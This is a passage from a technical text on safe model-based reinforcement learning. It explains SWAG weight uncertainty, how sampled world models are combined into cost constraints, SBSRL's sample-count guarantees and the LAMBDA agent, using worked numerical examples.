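When training ends, θ̄ becomes the mean of the Gaussian. The average of the squares minus the square of the average gives each weight's variance, and these variances form a diagonal matrix Σ_diag. The K stored deviations become the columns of a matrix D, which gives a second estimate:

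Σ_low = D Dᵀ / (K − 1)

Σ = ½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low).

Σ_low has low rank because it allows variation only along combinations of the stored deviations, which span at most K directions. The diagonal part adds a little independent variation to every weight. The factor ½ is needed because both parts include the variances of the individual weights. If K were large enough to include every snapshot, Σ would have nearly the right variance for each weight and about half the right covariance between each pair of weights.

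To draw a network, the program computes

θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) σ ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

where σ is the vector of standard deviations from Σ_diag, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and z₁ and z₂ are vectors of d and K standard normal numbers. (Here d is the number of weights, not the cost budget.) The last term is a random mixture of the stored deviations. It takes on the order of Kd operations, and the program never needs to write out Σ. With a million weights and K = 20, a draw takes about 20 million multiplications, compared with about 500 billion for a full covariance matrix.

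Each draw takes much more computation if the network has batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale their inputs using averages computed over the training data, and those averages are wrong for newly drawn weights. Maddox and colleagues found that predictions were significantly worse unless they recomputed the averages for each sampled network. On ImageNet this meant running a tenth of the training set through each of 30 sampled networks.

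They used K = 20 and 30 samples in most experiments. On smaller photographs, they trained for 300 epochs and took snapshots after epoch 160. On ImageNet, they started from published networks and trained for only 10 more epochs, taking four snapshots per epoch. In a test with one image network, about 3 samples were enough to match the test likelihood of the averaged weights alone, but accuracy took about 30 to stabilise. They used SGD almost throughout and left other optimisers such as Adam to future work. Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues (2021), in *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression*, trained with Adam first and switched to SGD for the snapshots.

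### A two-weight example

Suppose a network has two weights and training yields the snapshots (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). The mean is (1, 2) and the deviations from it are (0, 0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). Each weight has a variance of 0.08/3, or 0.027. With K = 3, the low-rank part has 0.04 in both diagonal entries and −0.04 in the other two, because one weight always rises when the other falls. Half the sum of the two parts is

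Σ = [0.033, −0.02; −0.02, 0.033].

The table gives the variance of the sum and the difference of the weights. Both rest on the same three snapshots.

| | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 0 | 0.107 |
| Diagonal form | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| SWAG | 0.027 | 0.107 |

Now suppose the model predicts cost as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a planner accepts a plan only if the predicted cost plus two standard deviations stays within the limit. For a plan with inputs (1, 1), all three snapshots predict a cost of exactly 3. The diagonal form still adds a margin of 0.46, and SWAG adds 0.33. If the limit is 3.4, the planner rejects the plan under the diagonal form and accepts it under SWAG. Wrongly rejecting a plan in this way lowers reward but does no harm.

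For a plan with inputs (−1, 1), the snapshots predict 1, 0.6 and 1.4. The diagonal form adds the same margin of 0.46 as before, but the margin computed from the spread of these predictions is 0.65. This error is dangerous because the planner will accept plans that come too close to the limit. SWAG gives 0.65. It matches exactly only because there are three snapshots, so dividing by K − 1 = 2 instead of 3 makes up for the halved covariance. With many snapshots in the same pattern, SWAG would recover three quarters of the variance of w₁ − w₂.

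The actual SWAG algorithm measures each snapshot's deviation from the running average at that time, because the final average is not yet available. If the running average starts with the first snapshot, the deviations here are (0, 0), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2), and SWAG's variance for w₁ − w₂ falls to 0.077. After many epochs the running average barely moves, so the difference is small. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) removes the difference by measuring deviations from the mean of the last K snapshots.

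Morimoto and colleagues write the low-rank part with the square of each entry of the deviations instead of the product D Dᵀ, so it becomes a second diagonal matrix. In the example, the sum and the difference would then both have a variance of 0.067, and the Gaussian would no longer show that the weights offset each other. Anyone using SWAG for a safety constraint should check which version the code implements.

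### Storage

With K = 20, SWAG stores 22 vectors the size of the network: the mean, the average of the squares and 20 deviations. For a layer of a million weights at four bytes each, that takes 88 megabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for a full covariance and 8 megabytes for the two Kronecker factors. The vectors can be kept in ordinary memory rather than on the graphics processor. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) also gives a count of K + 2 numbers per weight. Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026), in *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*, give three per weight, but they count the low-rank matrix as one vector although it has K columns.

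Storing 22 copies is no burden for a small dynamics model, but it can be for larger networks. In one comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), SWAG stored 208 million numbers, while the paper's own low-rank method stored 1.5 million.

### Why training might resemble sampling

The snapshots come from an optimiser, so it is not obvious that their spread is related to the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) argues that it might be. A version of the argument with one weight shows the main idea.

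Let the average loss over N training examples be ½aθ² near its minimum, so that a is the curvature. A batch of B examples gives the gradient aθ plus noise of variance c/B, where c measures how much the gradient differs from one example to the next. Each step multiplies θ by (1 − ηa) and adds noise of variance η²c/B. The pull towards the minimum and the noise eventually balance, and the variance v then stays the same from one step to the next:

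v = (1 − ηa)² v + η²c/B, so v ≈ ηc/(2aB) for small steps.

The posterior, by the same argument as for the Laplace approximation, is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Na). Both variances are inversely proportional to the curvature, and they are equal if

η = 2B/(Nc).

With 1,000 examples, batches of 50 and c = 1, the matching learning rate is 0.1. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size would double the variance of the snapshots without adding or removing any information about the weight. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also increases the variance. By Mandt and colleagues' formula, a common setting of 90 per cent makes it ten times larger.

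The formula for v does not include the dataset size N. If an agent's dataset grows from 1,000 transitions to 10,000 while η, B and c stay the same, the posterior variance falls tenfold, but the variance of the snapshots does not change. A learning rate that is right for the large dataset therefore makes the agent overconfident at the start of training, when it has the least data about the system.

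With many weights, each direction i has its own curvature aᵢ and noise cᵢ, and in the simplest case the variance of SGD's path along it is ηcᵢ/(2aᵢB). The posterior variance is 1/(Naᵢ). A single learning rate can make the two variances equal in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. Maddox and colleagues illustrate this case by adding equal noise to the gradients of a two-weight quadratic loss, and the path of SGD takes the shape of the correct Gaussian. Mandt and colleagues correct for unequal noise by multiplying each gradient by a matrix proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. Under their assumptions this gives exact posterior samples, but the matrix has d² entries, so storage is again a problem.

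In a trained network, the noise differs greatly between directions. Several studies cited in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) found that near a minimum it is roughly proportional to the curvature. Then aᵢ cancels from the formula, and the snapshots form a ball, spreading equally in every direction, whereas the posterior would be a long ellipsoid, wide in the directions where the data constrain the weights little.

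SWAG can greatly underestimate uncertainty, as it does in the two-sensor model from the previous section. The sensors always agreed during training, so every gradient changed both weights by the same amount. Apart from weight decay, which is not random, SGD never changes w₁ − w₂, and all the snapshots have the same value for it despite its large posterior variance. Even if we tune the learning rate until the snapshots have the correct variance for w₁ + w₂, and store many deviations, SWAG gives an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.33 when the sensors read (3, −3). The correct value is 4.2, and even the diagonal Laplace approximation gave 0.93. The 0.33 comes from the diagonal part of SWAG's covariance.

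### Which assumptions fail

Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, with some noise in every direction and the same covariance throughout the region that the weights visit. They also assume that the learning rate is small enough to treat the steps as continuous motion, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariance they predicted for the weights closely matched the one they measured.

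Maddox and colleagues tested the second and fourth assumptions on deep image networks. For the second, they measured the noise summed over all directions. It was nearly constant during the phase in which SWAG takes its snapshots, as the theory requires, but it was also very small. They attribute this to the networks having so many weights that some directions have no noise, as with w₁ − w₂ above. With the measured noise, Mandt and colleagues' formula gave an optimal learning rate of about 4, whereas the practical value was about 0.1. If the formula held, the variance of the snapshots would be 40 times too small, but its assumptions fail here, so the actual size of the error is uncertain.

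The fourth assumption fails. At the end of training a 164-layer network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 3,580 and the smallest was −272, so the loss curved downward in at least one direction and the weights were not at a local minimum. Maddox and colleagues also cite work that found directions in which the loss is completely flat.

They also justify SWAG by linking it to the Laplace approximation. Under certain conditions, the errors of SGD follow a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹, where H is the curvature and C the covariance of the gradients. If the model has the right form, C equals H and the covariance reduces to H⁻¹, as in the Laplace approximation. But this result applies to learning rates that decay towards zero. With the constant rate that SWAG uses, setting C equal to H gives the ball described above.

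The theory is therefore a reason to try SWAG, but it does not determine how large the variances should be. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by how well the network predicts held-out data. They also tried multiplying the covariance by different constants and found that one half worked best in repeated runs. Nasution and colleagues leave this multiplier for the user to set. Changing the multiplier can correct the Gaussian's overall size but not its shape. Tuning it on held-out data also has the same weakness as tuning the Laplace prior that way.

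### The cross-sections of the loss

The main evidence that SWAG's covariance has the right shape is a set of plots. Maddox and colleagues found the directions in which SWAG's Gaussian varies most for the 164-layer network, trained on photographs in 100 classes. They then moved the weights away from the mean along each direction and recorded the loss. The loss included weight decay, so a slow rise means a wide posterior. The loss rose more slowly in the directions where SWAG had more variance. In planes through pairs of these directions, the contours of the loss lined up well with SWAG's Gaussian. They found the same pattern in other image networks. SWAG's diagonal form had almost no variance along these directions, which is a good reason to store the deviations.

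The plots cover only directions that training visited. Maddox and colleagues note that the path lies in a tiny part of the weight space, that a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, and that SWAG probably underestimates the variance in such a direction. They add, citing Gur-Ari and colleagues, that the path follows directions of high curvature, where small changes in the weights have a large effect on the predictions. Covering these directions helps when the test data resemble the training data, but it may not help an agent in an unfamiliar state, because the predictions there can depend on weights that the training data never constrained.

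### Later measurements

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that the weights varied most in the directions where the loss valley was narrow. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to recognise handwritten digits, tracked the 2,500 weights between those layers for 10 epochs, and computed the principal components of the path, the perpendicular directions that account for the most movement. They measured the valley's width in each direction by how far the weights could move before the loss rose by a factor of e, about 2.7. Where the valley was twice as wide, the variance was about one sixteenth as large, whereas in a Gaussian posterior it would be four times as large. The relation held for several learning rates and batch sizes. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) later tried to derive this relation mathematically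 for networks without nonlinear units, and found unequal fluctuations even with a single layer, unless there were far more data than weights.

Feng and Tu also found that the weights drifted steadily along the first principal component for much longer than an epoch. SWAG cannot distinguish drift from fluctuation, so if the weights are still drifting when it takes its snapshots, the largest variance in its Gaussian may reflect unfinished training more than uncertainty about the weights.

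Kühn and Rosenow argue that principal component analysis distorted these results, because a short path gives poor estimates of the directions. They instead measured the variance along 5,000 directions of highest curvature in a small image network. The variance was about constant in those with higher curvature. Below a certain curvature, it fell in proportion to the curvature, so flatter directions had less variance, as Feng and Tu had found.

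The cause is the usual practice of using each example exactly once per epoch. The gradient noise then sums to zero over the epoch, so later batches cancel the push from earlier ones. This has little effect in steep directions, because the loss pulls the weights back long before the epoch ends, but in flat directions the weights retain each push until later batches cancel it. If one direction in the flatter group has a hundredth of the curvature of another, its posterior variance should be 100 times larger (given a weak prior), but its variance under SGD is 100 times smaller.

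These findings are hard to reconcile with SWAG's cross-sections. The networks differ in size, and SWAG takes its snapshots at a deliberately high learning rate after ordinary training ends. But SWAG's path is also short, since its low-rank part comes from 20 snapshots, so Kühn and Rosenow's criticism of principal components may apply to the cross-sections too. Both groups compared the variance with the shape of the loss, not with samples from the posterior. Kühn and Rosenow's explanation is the most convincing here because it rests on a feature of nearly all training and predicts a specific error. The Gaussian would have too little variance in the directions that the data constrain least, which is unsafe.

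With little data, SWAG can also overestimate the variance. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happens because gradients on small training sets are weak and noisy, so the weights wander instead of staying near a minimum. Some runs failed, meaning that the loss was no longer a number or there were fewer than two snapshots. On a synthetic problem with 30 training examples, 58 per cent of 50 runs succeeded. The rate rose to 88 per cent with 50 examples and 100 per cent with 200. On four real datasets, between 76 and 88 per cent of runs succeeded with 30 examples. An agent that has just begun to collect data could therefore get a variance that is far too large or no usable Gaussian, and it would need some other source of caution until it has a few hundred observations.

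## Turning sampled networks into a safety constraint

An agent with a Gaussian over the weights of its world model must still decide whether a policy is safe enough to run. With a single trained network, it would have one predicted cost to compare with the budget d. Each network drawn from the Gaussian predicts a different cost, and some of these costs may be above the budget while others are below it.

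### From weights to a decision

To check a policy π, the agent goes through five steps:

1. Draw S weight vectors θ₁, …, θ_S from N(μ, Σ).
2. Simulate π in each of the S networks, from the same starting states.
3. For each network, add up the predicted costs along every rollout and average over the rollouts. This gives C_j, an estimate of J_c(π, θ_j). If the rollouts are shorter than an episode, a cost critic can estimate the rest.
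4. Combine C₁, …, C_S into one number.
5. Compare that number with d.

Step 3 averages over rollouts because a world model usually outputs a distribution over next states, so two rollouts with the same weights can differ. Suppose the expected cost varies between networks with a standard deviation of 3, and the cost of a single episode varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 4. With one rollout per network, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, and most of that spread is noise in the system. Averaging 16 rollouts per network reduces the standard deviation to √(9 + 16/16), about 3.2, and nearly all of the remaining spread is epistemic.

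### Four ways to combine the costs

Suppose five networks predict costs of 14, 18, 21, 23 and 31, and the budget is 25. There are four common rules for step 4:

- The **mean** is the sum of the costs divided by S.
- The **mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation** is C̄ + κs, where C̄ is the mean, s is the standard deviation of the S costs and κ is a number the designer chooses.
- A **quantile** is a level that a chosen share of the costs does not exceed. The 80 per cent quantile here is 23, since four of the five costs are 23 or less. **Conditional value at risk** is the average of the costs in the worst share, so for the worst 40 per cent it is the average of 23 and 31.
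- The **maximum** is the largest of the S costs.

| Rule | Combined cost | Within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4 | Yes |
| Mean + 0.5 s.d. | 24.6 | Yes |
| Mean + 1 s.d. | 27.7 | No |
| 80% quantile | 23 | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 40% | 27 | No |
| Maximum | 31 | No |

In the mean, the prediction of 14 offsets the prediction of 31. That would be reasonable if the system switched between these behaviours from one episode to the next, but it has only one set of dynamics. If the prediction of 31 is right, the policy exceeds its budget on average for as long as the agent runs it.

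Adding a multiple of the standard deviation uses all the draws and changes smoothly with the policy, but it also penalises unexpectedly low costs. If the lowest prediction fell from 14 to 4, the mean plus one standard deviation would rise from 27.7 to 29.3, although no network would predict more harm. A quantile avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the highest prediction were 300 instead of 31, the 80 per cent quantile would still be 23, while the conditional value at risk would rise to 161.5. With so few draws, both measures depend on one or two networks, and the conditional value at risk for the worst 20 per cent is the maximum.

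Any of the rules except the plain mean can serve as a pessimistic constraint. LAMBDA uses the maximum, which needs no extra setting, though its strictness depends on the number of draws.

### One draw for the whole rollout

In step 2, each network's weights stay fixed until the rollout ends. Drawing new weights at every time step would give the wrong spread.

Suppose a rollout has 15 steps and a sampled network misjudges the cost of each step by an error with a standard deviation of 1. With fixed weights, a network that underestimates a car's braking distance at the first step will also underestimate it at later steps, so the same error occurs 15 times and the total error has a standard deviation of 15. With new weights at every step, the errors are independent and largely cancel. Their variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9. If a policy has a mean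 cost of 18, adding one standard deviation gives 33 with fixed weights and 21.9 with redrawn ones. With a budget of 25, an agent that redrew the weights would wrongly accept the policy.

Fixed weights don't always give the wider spread. If the error is a steady pull to the left that raises the cost on eight steps and lowers it equally on seven, fixed weights give a standard deviation of 1 and redrawn weights still give 3.9. Weights should stay fixed because the real system's dynamics do. The simulation should draw new process noise at each step because noise in the real system changes from step to step.

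Chua and colleagues tried both schemes with ensembles of five networks. They prefer the fixed version in principle because it treats the dynamics as constant and separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In their experiments, how they simulated uncertainty had only a minor effect on performance, less than the type of network did. But they measured reward, which their planner averaged over rollouts. An average is less sensitive to spread than a maximum, so their result is weak evidence that redrawing is harmless in a safety constraint.

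Some robust control methods make a different error by assuming the worst at each step separately. For the car with a steady pull, they would assume a pull to the left on some bends and to the right on others, even though a steady pull is always to the same side. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compares such a method with a new one that simulates each sampled function over the whole horizon. On a simulated lane change, the older method's set of possible positions grew exponentially and became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. The new method covered all 51 steps, and with enough samples its set of positions stayed inside the track.

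### Why the maximum is not a worst case

The maximum covers only the networks the agent drew. One draw has a 0.9 chance of giving a cost below the 90th percentile of costs under the Gaussian, and the chance that five draws all do so is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The maximum of five draws therefore has only a 41 per cent chance of exceeding the 90th percentile. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 29 draws, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05. The same chance of exceeding the 99th percentile takes 299 draws.

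If the costs follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum is the mean plus 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and the mean plus 2.04 standard deviations for 30. The number of draws is therefore a safety setting, even if the designer chose it to save computing time. For a policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, increasing the draws from five to 30 raises the expected maximum from about 27 to about 32.

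The maximum of five is also noisy. About one network in five predicts that this policy will exceed a budget of 25, but five draws will all stay within it 32 per cent of the time. An agent that tests many such policies will therefore accept some by chance.

These probabilities apply to a policy that the agent chose before drawing the networks. If the agent adjusts the policy against the same five networks for long enough, it can find a policy with a low cost in those five and a high cost in most others. Drawing new networks at each update reduces this problem. A final check with networks not used in training gives a fairer estimate.

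More draws cannot correct a Gaussian that is too narrow. In the two-sensor example from the previous section, SWAG gave a standard deviation of 0.33 where the correct value was 4.2. The maximum of 29 draws would add a margin of only about 0.67. The Gaussian must therefore also be calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty agrees with the real errors.

### Requiring safety under every sampled model

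Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many draws are enough in a setting where the model is a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M functions f¹, …, f^M before training begins. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the Gaussian process's mean, subject to

J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every m from 1 to M.

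This is the maximum rule with a safety margin Δ_ζ. The proof requires one of the M functions to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics at every state and action. A policy that stays within the reduced budget under all M functions also does so under the close one, so the agent doesn't have to identify which one is close. The margin covers the remaining difference between that function and the real system.

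SBSRL draws the samples from the prior, before the agent has any data. After each episode, it clips every function to the Gaussian process's updated confidence interval. For example, if a function returns 3.0 for some state and action and the interval there runs from 1.2 to 1.8, SBSRL lowers the value to 1.8. As long as the true value lies in the interval, clipping cannot move the function further from it, so the function that started close to the true one remains at least as close.

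#### The number of samples

Vignola and colleagues adapt a theorem by Prajapat and colleagues. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at least one of the M functions is within ζ of the true dynamics if

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here d_x is the number of state variables, and B bounds how far the true dynamics are from the prior mean, in a norm that the kernel defines. The quantity φ(ζ) is defined so that a function drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)).

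The formula follows in three steps. First, the true dynamics are not at the centre of the prior, and moving the target from the centre to the true function multiplies the probability of a close sample by at least exp(−B²/2). Second, all d_x state variables must be close at once. The Gaussian process models them independently, so their probabilities multiply, and one sample is close with a probability of at least

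p = exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

Third, the chance that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M, and requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the lemma. The same calculation gave 29 draws above, where p was 0.1.

For example, if d_x = 2, B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, the exponent is 2 × (2 + 3) = 10, so p is about 1 in 22,000 and the lemma requires about 66,000 samples. Lowering δ to 0.01 for greater confidence raises the requirement only to about 101,000, but adding a third state variable with δ still at 0.05 raises it to about 9.8 million. Increasing B from 2 to 3 with two state variables has the same effect.

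A smaller tolerance ζ also needs more samples, because φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Prajapat and colleagues show that for Matérn kernels, a common family that allows fairly rough functions, the number of samples can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ζ. It grows more slowly for the smoother squared-exponential kernel.

The tolerance cannot be large, however, because the margin is

Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w

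where T is the number of steps, C_max the largest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the process noise. The factor T² appears because the simulated and real trajectories can separate at any of the T steps, and each separation can affect the cost of up to T steps. With two state variables, 50 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 gives a margin of 35. That is impossible for a budget of 5. A tolerance of 0.0001 gives a margin of 3.5, which leaves 1.5 of the budget to use.

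#### What the lemma assumes

The lemma requires the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean to lie in the kernel's function space, with a norm of at most B. The user must know B in advance. Data alone cannot establish it, since two functions can agree at every observed point and have very different norms. For the full safety theorem, Vignola and colleagues also assume that the process noise is Gaussian and that at least one policy is safe under every model the prior allows. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL selects has an expected cost within the budget on the real system. Individual episodes can still exceed the budget.

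Scenario optimisation, an older method that also imposes constraints on random samples, bounds the probability of a violation under the distribution that produced the samples. Its guarantee applies to the real system only if that system comes from the same distribution. The figure of 29 draws has the same limitation, because the true dynamics need not be a random draw from the Gaussian process.

The lemma concerns Gaussian processes and does not carry over to Gaussian weights, because it relies on a known lower bound on the chance that a sample lands close to the true function. There is no such bound for a Gaussian over all of a network's weights. The true dynamics may not be within ζ of any function the network can represent, and a Gaussian around one trained solution may give almost no probability to the weights that would come closest. A Gaussian over only the final layer is closer to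 the lemma's setting, because a linear function of Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process. But the lemma would then require the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean to be an exact linear combination of the network's learned features, and the user would again have to know a bound B. Vignola and colleagues describe the neural-network version of SBSRL as a heuristic that does not inherit their theorems.

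### Experiments with few samples

Prajapat and colleagues needed only 70 sampled functions, far fewer than the illustration requires, to control a simulated pendulum with a tolerance of 0.002 and a stated safety probability of 99.9 per cent. They drew these functions from the posterior after 36 observations, which had already narrowed the distribution so much that roughly one sample in ten was close enough. They estimated that proportion by sampling instead of calculating a strict bound. For a car with a larger unknown component, they tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, and the predicted set of positions became tighter with each increase. Even for the pendulum, one iteration of the optimiser took about 105 milliseconds, much longer than the simulated time step of 15 milliseconds.

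Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The constraints limited the pendulum's speed and the cart's distance from the centre. They used 30 sampled models and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SBSRL satisfied the constraints in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the constraints only to the mean model violated them in both tasks. This comparison is the most direct evidence in the paper for using several samples.

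Vignola and colleagues chose 30 samples to match the computation of an earlier algorithm, ActSafe, rather than deriving the number from the lemma. With the illustrative values above, the lemma guarantees only about a 0.14 per cent chance that 30 samples include a close function. The main experiments also redrew the model at every step, which their theory does not cover. In a separate comparison, they kept each sampled function fixed for whole rollouts. Functions drawn once from the prior caused no violations, while those drawn from the posterior in every episode caused small violations on the cart task, averaging 0.025 in the worst evaluation episodes against a budget of 1.5. All three versions earned similar rewards, so these tasks did not expose the error that redrawing can cause. However, the tasks have few state variables and simple dynamics.

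For larger problems, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. In one test, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around a stack of tyres to reach a goal, with the agent making 60 control decisions a second. The input had 45 dimensions because it included past measurements and commands to compensate for delays. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15, so light contact with the tyres was acceptable. Before driving the car, the agent trained on 25,000 real transitions collected by a safe but slow policy.

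Over 75 further episodes, SBSRL improved on the first policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget. A version that used the mean of the five cost estimates started from the same trained networks and had higher costs. The comparison is useful because it was run on a real machine, but it used only three seeds, and the networks did not have Gaussian weights.

They also ran the ensemble version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. It satisfied the constraint in all of them and earned about as much reward as the version that used the mean. When they varied the number of networks on the cart task, five were enough to stay within the budget. Larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward, as one would expect if taking the maximum over more networks makes the constraint stricter.

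### Caution, exploration and infeasible constraints

A pessimistic constraint rules out the plans with the most uncertain costs, which are often the ones the agent would learn the most from. Suppose a robot's known route has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while an unexplored shortcut has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 16. The highest of five sampled costs averages about 12 for the known route and 27 for the shortcut, so with a budget of 25 the robot will reject the shortcut more often than not, even if its true cost is 8. If the robot can safely explore the first few metres and halve the standard deviation, the shortcut's average falls to about 17, which is within the budget.

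The agent needs a reason to explore those first few metres. Many algorithms add a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and LAMBDA uses an optimistic estimate of reward alongside its pessimistic estimate of cost. SBSRL adds a second constraint, which requires the total uncertainty along a simulated rollout to exceed a threshold. The agent gives up reward only when the policy with the highest reward wouldn't visit enough uncertain states to meet this constraint. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that ignored reward for their first three or five episodes.

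The threshold still needs tuning. If it is too high, no safe policy can meet it, and SBSRL drops the requirement and ends deliberate exploration too early. If it is too low, learning takes longer. Deliberate exploration should end when the data leave so little uncertainty that no safe policy can meet the threshold. Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is then nearly as good as any the agent could reach by gradual changes through safe policies. Better policies may exist outside this set. For example, a car might be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but every policy halfway between the two would hit it. An agent that starts on the left may then never learn to pass on the right.

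If uncertainty is high enough, no policy satisfies the safety constraint. For example, if the safest policy has a mean cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 12, its expected maximum over five draws is about 26, which exceeds a budget of 25. A wheeled robot, unlike a drone in flight, can usually satisfy the constraint by standing still, which has zero cost, but it then collects no useful data and its uncertainty never falls.

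Vignola and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that there is an initial safe policy that stays within the budget, with some margin, under every model the prior allows. Clipping keeps the sampled functions within the prior's original limits, so this policy remains acceptable in every later episode. Prajapat and colleagues replan at every time step, so they need a similar guarantee that a safe plan will exist at the next step. They obtain it by discarding sampled functions whose predictions turn out to be too far from the observed state. An agent that refits a Gaussian over weights and draws new networks has neither protection. A new draw can be more pessimistic than all the earlier ones, so a policy that passed in one episode can fail in the next even though the real system has not changed.

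Software can return a policy even when no policy is feasible. Many programs replace the constraint with a penalty for exceeding the budget, as Vignola and colleagues did in their Gaussian-process experiments, and maximising reward minus a penalty always produces some policy. If the program instead adjusts a multiplier λ on the cost, λ keeps rising while the estimated cost is above d, until the reward has almost no influence. In either case, the agent should compare the final cost estimate with the budget before it runs the policy. If the estimate is too high, the agent can return to a policy known to be safe and collect more data with it, as the race car's operators did before online learning began.

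## LAMBDA: a Gaussian world model in constrained reinforcement learning

LAMBDA (Lagrangian Model-Based Agent), by As and colleagues, applies the whole procedure to simulated robots that see through a camera. It fits a SWAG Gaussian to the weights of a world model and draws five networks from it. The agent improves its policy using the highest of the five reward estimates and checks its cost budget using the highest of the five cost estimates. In six benchmark tasks, LAMBDA exceeded its cost budget during training but was within it by the end.

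### The training loop

LAMBDA first collects some episodes by acting at random. It then repeats five steps:

1. Train the world model on stored sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs, and update the Gaussian from the weights that training passes through.
2. Draw five weight vectors and simulate the current policy in each of the five networks, starting from states inferred from the stored data.
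3. Keep the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate.
4. Use them to update the critics, the policy and the multiplier that weighs cost against reward.
5. After a number of these updates, run the policy in the environment and store what happens.

LAMBDA does not use the five networks in step 5. It does not check individual actions against them while the robot is moving, so any caution in the robot's behavior has to come from how LAMBDA trained the policy.

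A single camera image leaves out much of what the robot needs to know, such as an obstacle behind it. LAMBDA therefore uses a recurrent state space model, a type of world model that summarises past images and actions in a vector called the latent state. Part of this vector follows deterministically from the previous state and action, and part is random. At each time step, training minimises a loss of the form

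−log p(o | s) − log p(r | s) − log p(c | s) + KL(q ‖ p)

where o is the image, r the reward, c the cost and s the latent state. The first three terms reward accurate predictions of what the robot saw, earned and damaged. In the last term, p is the model's prediction of the latent state before the new image arrives, and q is its estimate afterwards. Bringing the two together teaches the model to predict latent states without images, which it must do in a rollout. The cost in these tasks is zero or one at each step, so the model outputs a probability of harm.

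The distribution q, which papers on such models often call a posterior, is over latent states for one fixed network, whereas LAMBDA's Gaussian is over network weights.

### Adapting SWAG to changing data

Maddox and colleagues designed SWAG for a network that already fits a fixed dataset. LAMBDA's dataset grows as the agent acts, and the policy that collects the newest episodes may visit different states than earlier policies did. A plain average over all weight snapshots would give early snapshots, trained on less data, as much influence as the latest ones.

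As and colleagues replace the plain averages with decaying ones. LAMBDA takes no snapshots for the first 500 training steps, then takes one every 200 steps and updates the mean as

θ̄ ← 0.8 θ̄ + 0.2 θ.

It updates the average of the squared weights in the same way. The latest snapshot has a share of 0.2 in the mean, the one before it 0.16, and one taken ten snapshots ago only about 0.02. The low-rank part of the covariance uses the last 20 deviations, which cover 4,000 training steps. LAMBDA replaces SWAG's constant learning rate with a cyclic one, which rises and falls repeatedly. When the rate is high, the larger steps move the weights further, so successive snapshots differ more.

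The weights also drift because the data keep changing, and SWAG's variance estimate includes this drift. If new data push one weight up by 0.01 between snapshots, with no random movement, the decaying mean stays 0.04 behind the current weight, and the Gaussian's standard deviation for that weight is also about 0.04. A network drawn from the Gaussian is therefore a mixture of recent versions of the model, including some trained on less data.

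This could be useful early in training, when surprising data change the weights quickly and the agent should be cautious. It could also mislead, because if the agent settles into a routine and stops collecting new kinds of data, the weights stop drifting and the variance falls, although the agent has learned nothing about the places it avoids. As and colleagues judged the Gaussian by the complete agent's performance, which does not show whether the Gaussian's variances were the right size.

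### The highest of five estimates

The problem As and colleagues want to solve is

maximise over π the highest J(π, θ), subject to the highest J_c(π, θ) ≤ d,

where both maxima run over all plausible weights θ. Searching all plausible weights is intractable, so As and colleagues approximate each maximum with posterior samples. With five draws the estimates are

Ĵ = max(R₁, …, R₅) and Ĵ_c = max(C₁, …, C₅)

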